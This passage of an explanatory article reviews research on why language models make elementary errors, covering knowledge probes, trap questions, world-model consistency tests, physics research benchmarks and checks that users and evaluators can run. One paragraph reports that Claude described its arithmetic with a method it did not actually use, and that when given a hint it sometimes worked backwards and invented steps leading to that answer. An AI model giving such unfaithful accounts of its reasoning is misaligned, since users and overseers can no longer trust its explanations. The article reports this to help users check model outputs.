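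Two separate questions, called probes, tested whether the model could recall the decisive fact about each scientist. In another version of the test, the prompt included both scientists' profiles. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Model and reasoning | All questions | Both probes right | At least one probe wrong | Profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
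| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 39.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 6.3 | 37.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6 | 6.0 | 27.9 | 0.0 |

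Missing facts matter, because every model did worse on questions where it got a probe wrong. But between 36% and 80% of each model's errors came on questions where it had answered both probes correctly. Gemini's 80% looks worse than it is because Gemini got both probes right for about 98% of the questions, so most of its few errors were bound to fall among them. The "Both probes right" column is a fairer measure and ranges from 2% to 34%.

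Some correct answers to probes may have been lucky guesses, which would make the models seem to know more than they did. Still, the models had almost no trouble comparing two scientists when the prompt contained their profiles. The difficulty was recalling the facts and applying them at the same time, as it was in judging whether Joe Biden's birth year was odd.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can override the fact that should decide the question, but they did not measure how often the associations appeared in training text. A simple preference for famous names can't explain the errors, because every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

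The same thing can happen when the decisive fact is in the question. Many models advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to get there too. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions to mislead models in this way. Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Because the questions were meant to mislead, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show that a wrong answer is not enough to conclude that a model lacks the knowledge.

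### Whether one inconsistency predicts others

The last step of the argument is to generalize from an error in one subject to the rest of a model's reasoning. Song and colleagues distinguish between failures that come from a model's basic design and affect many tasks, and failures limited to one area. A single error can't show which kind it is, so researchers have to test how widely the model fails on other tasks.

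Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tried this with networks that learned only from turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network with a true map would allow the same onward routes after each one and score 1. The researchers also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random valid one. The last four columns show the percentage of trips the network completed by a valid route.

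| Routes used in training | Same-place score | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The three networks looked almost equally good without detours, but the one with the most consistent map handled detours far better. Even its map was badly wrong, with streets that ran in impossible directions. A test of the networks' internal states had been reassuring, because a simple formula could usually recover the current intersection from them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that such tests can make a network's picture of the world look more accurate than it is.

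Something other than consistency may explain the difference, though. One network was trained on 91 million random routes, the other on 2.9 million shortest routes. Many of the random routes would also have looked like trips with detours.

Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed where everyone sat. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different judgments about which further statements could be true. It scored 0.21 for consistency, where 1 would be fully consistent.

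The tests by Hu and colleagues offer weak evidence of a wider link. Gemini did best on the everyday questions, followed by GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and the order was the same on the scientist questions when the models used little or no reasoning. But the tests covered only four models, both used traps, and Gemini helped write the scientist questions. Overall, inconsistency seems to predict trouble on closely related tasks, but none of these studies shows that it predicts errors in a different field.

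### Elementary errors beside research problems

Results from 2026 are strong evidence that a model can make elementary errors and still reason well elsewhere. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, until the experts found errors in their own solutions. AI agents have also solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids.

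The same model, Astra, usually failed to follow the chain of facts from Einstein's birthplace when it could not write out the steps. Test conditions explain much of this contrast, because in the physics test Astra could write out its reasoning, run programs and spend hours on a problem. Many well-known elementary errors come from systems that answer immediately, such as Google's AI Overviews, and those are often not the systems that solve research problems.

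Some errors in the physics test resemble giving the usual first digit of π after the prompt has changed its value. One problem required the models to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. In another, Opus used the starting values from a related paper instead of the ones in the question. An elementary error can therefore suggest what kind of mistake to look for in harder work, but not how common it will be.

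Critics make the good point that all these problems have answers someone can check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation like this only after building a theory, choosing a question worth asking and turning it into something one can calculate. In their experience, current agents are not good at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and when asked to propose new problems, they tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers say that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

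The one problem that Astra missed also fits the critics' case. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the information was slightly imprecise, as it often is in research. The test also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid, and reports that some of the remaining failures involve missing arguments and the structure of the theory, not just algebra.

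This is a strong reason not to assume that success in physics calculations carries over to open-ended work. But the original argument still fails, because "Is 2027 next year?" also has a checkable answer. Getting it wrong is no better evidence of a model's judgment in choosing research problems than solving 49 physics problems is. One clear error is enough, though, to show that the model can be confidently wrong about something simple.

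### What users and evaluators can do

Asking a model to write out its steps before it answers often reduces its errors. More reasoning cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it barely reduced GPT's errors and didn't reduce Gemini's. Writing out the steps also removed most of GPT-4o's errors on two-step questions.

The steps a model writes out are useful as working, but they may not describe how it got its answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but Anthropic found that it had used a different method. When given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. It is therefore better to leave the expected answer out of the question and to check each step separately.

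Asking the question in reverse can expose a contradiction. If a model names someone's mother, a user can open a new conversation and ask for that woman's children. If the model gives a different name, that is a reason to look the answer up, though she may have several children. If it can't answer, that is weaker evidence of an error, because even GPT-5 could recall some facts in only one direction.

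A user can also ask separate questions about the facts behind an answer. With high reasoning, Claude chose the wrong scientist 2.6% of the time when it answered both such questions correctly and 28.9% of the time when it didn't. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek without reasoning (34.5% and 41.3%), so the check would have helped its users little. Users can see whether the separate answers fit the first one, but they can't always tell whether those answers are right. Hu and colleagues recommend such comparisons but have not yet tested them as a remedy.

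**Naming the country** is the easiest of these checks, and it more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on questions about Portugal.

**Using a calendar or database** is better still when one exists. GPT-4o converted dates far more accurately with a calendar function than with web search. In the test by Hu and colleagues, supplying the scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors. They also compared ways of detecting wrong answers from a small Llama model, scored from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection. On the full set of questions, methods based on the model's uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58, while checking the answer against both profiles scored 0.99. Looking up the answer is therefore a much more reliable check than measuring the model's uncertainty. The source still has to match the question, as Opus's borrowed starting values show.

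Scoring sets of linked questions matters most to people who evaluate models. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. The program would get a nearly perfect score on a test that checks one move at a time, even though it doesn't track the board. Similarly, sets of reworded logic questions revealed many errors by GPT-5.4-mini that the original wording had hidden.

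A useful set of test questions includes at least one where the familiar answer is wrong, and separate questions about each fact the model needs. If evaluators compare models with people, both should get the same help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people got instructions, practice and feedback, but the models got none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.
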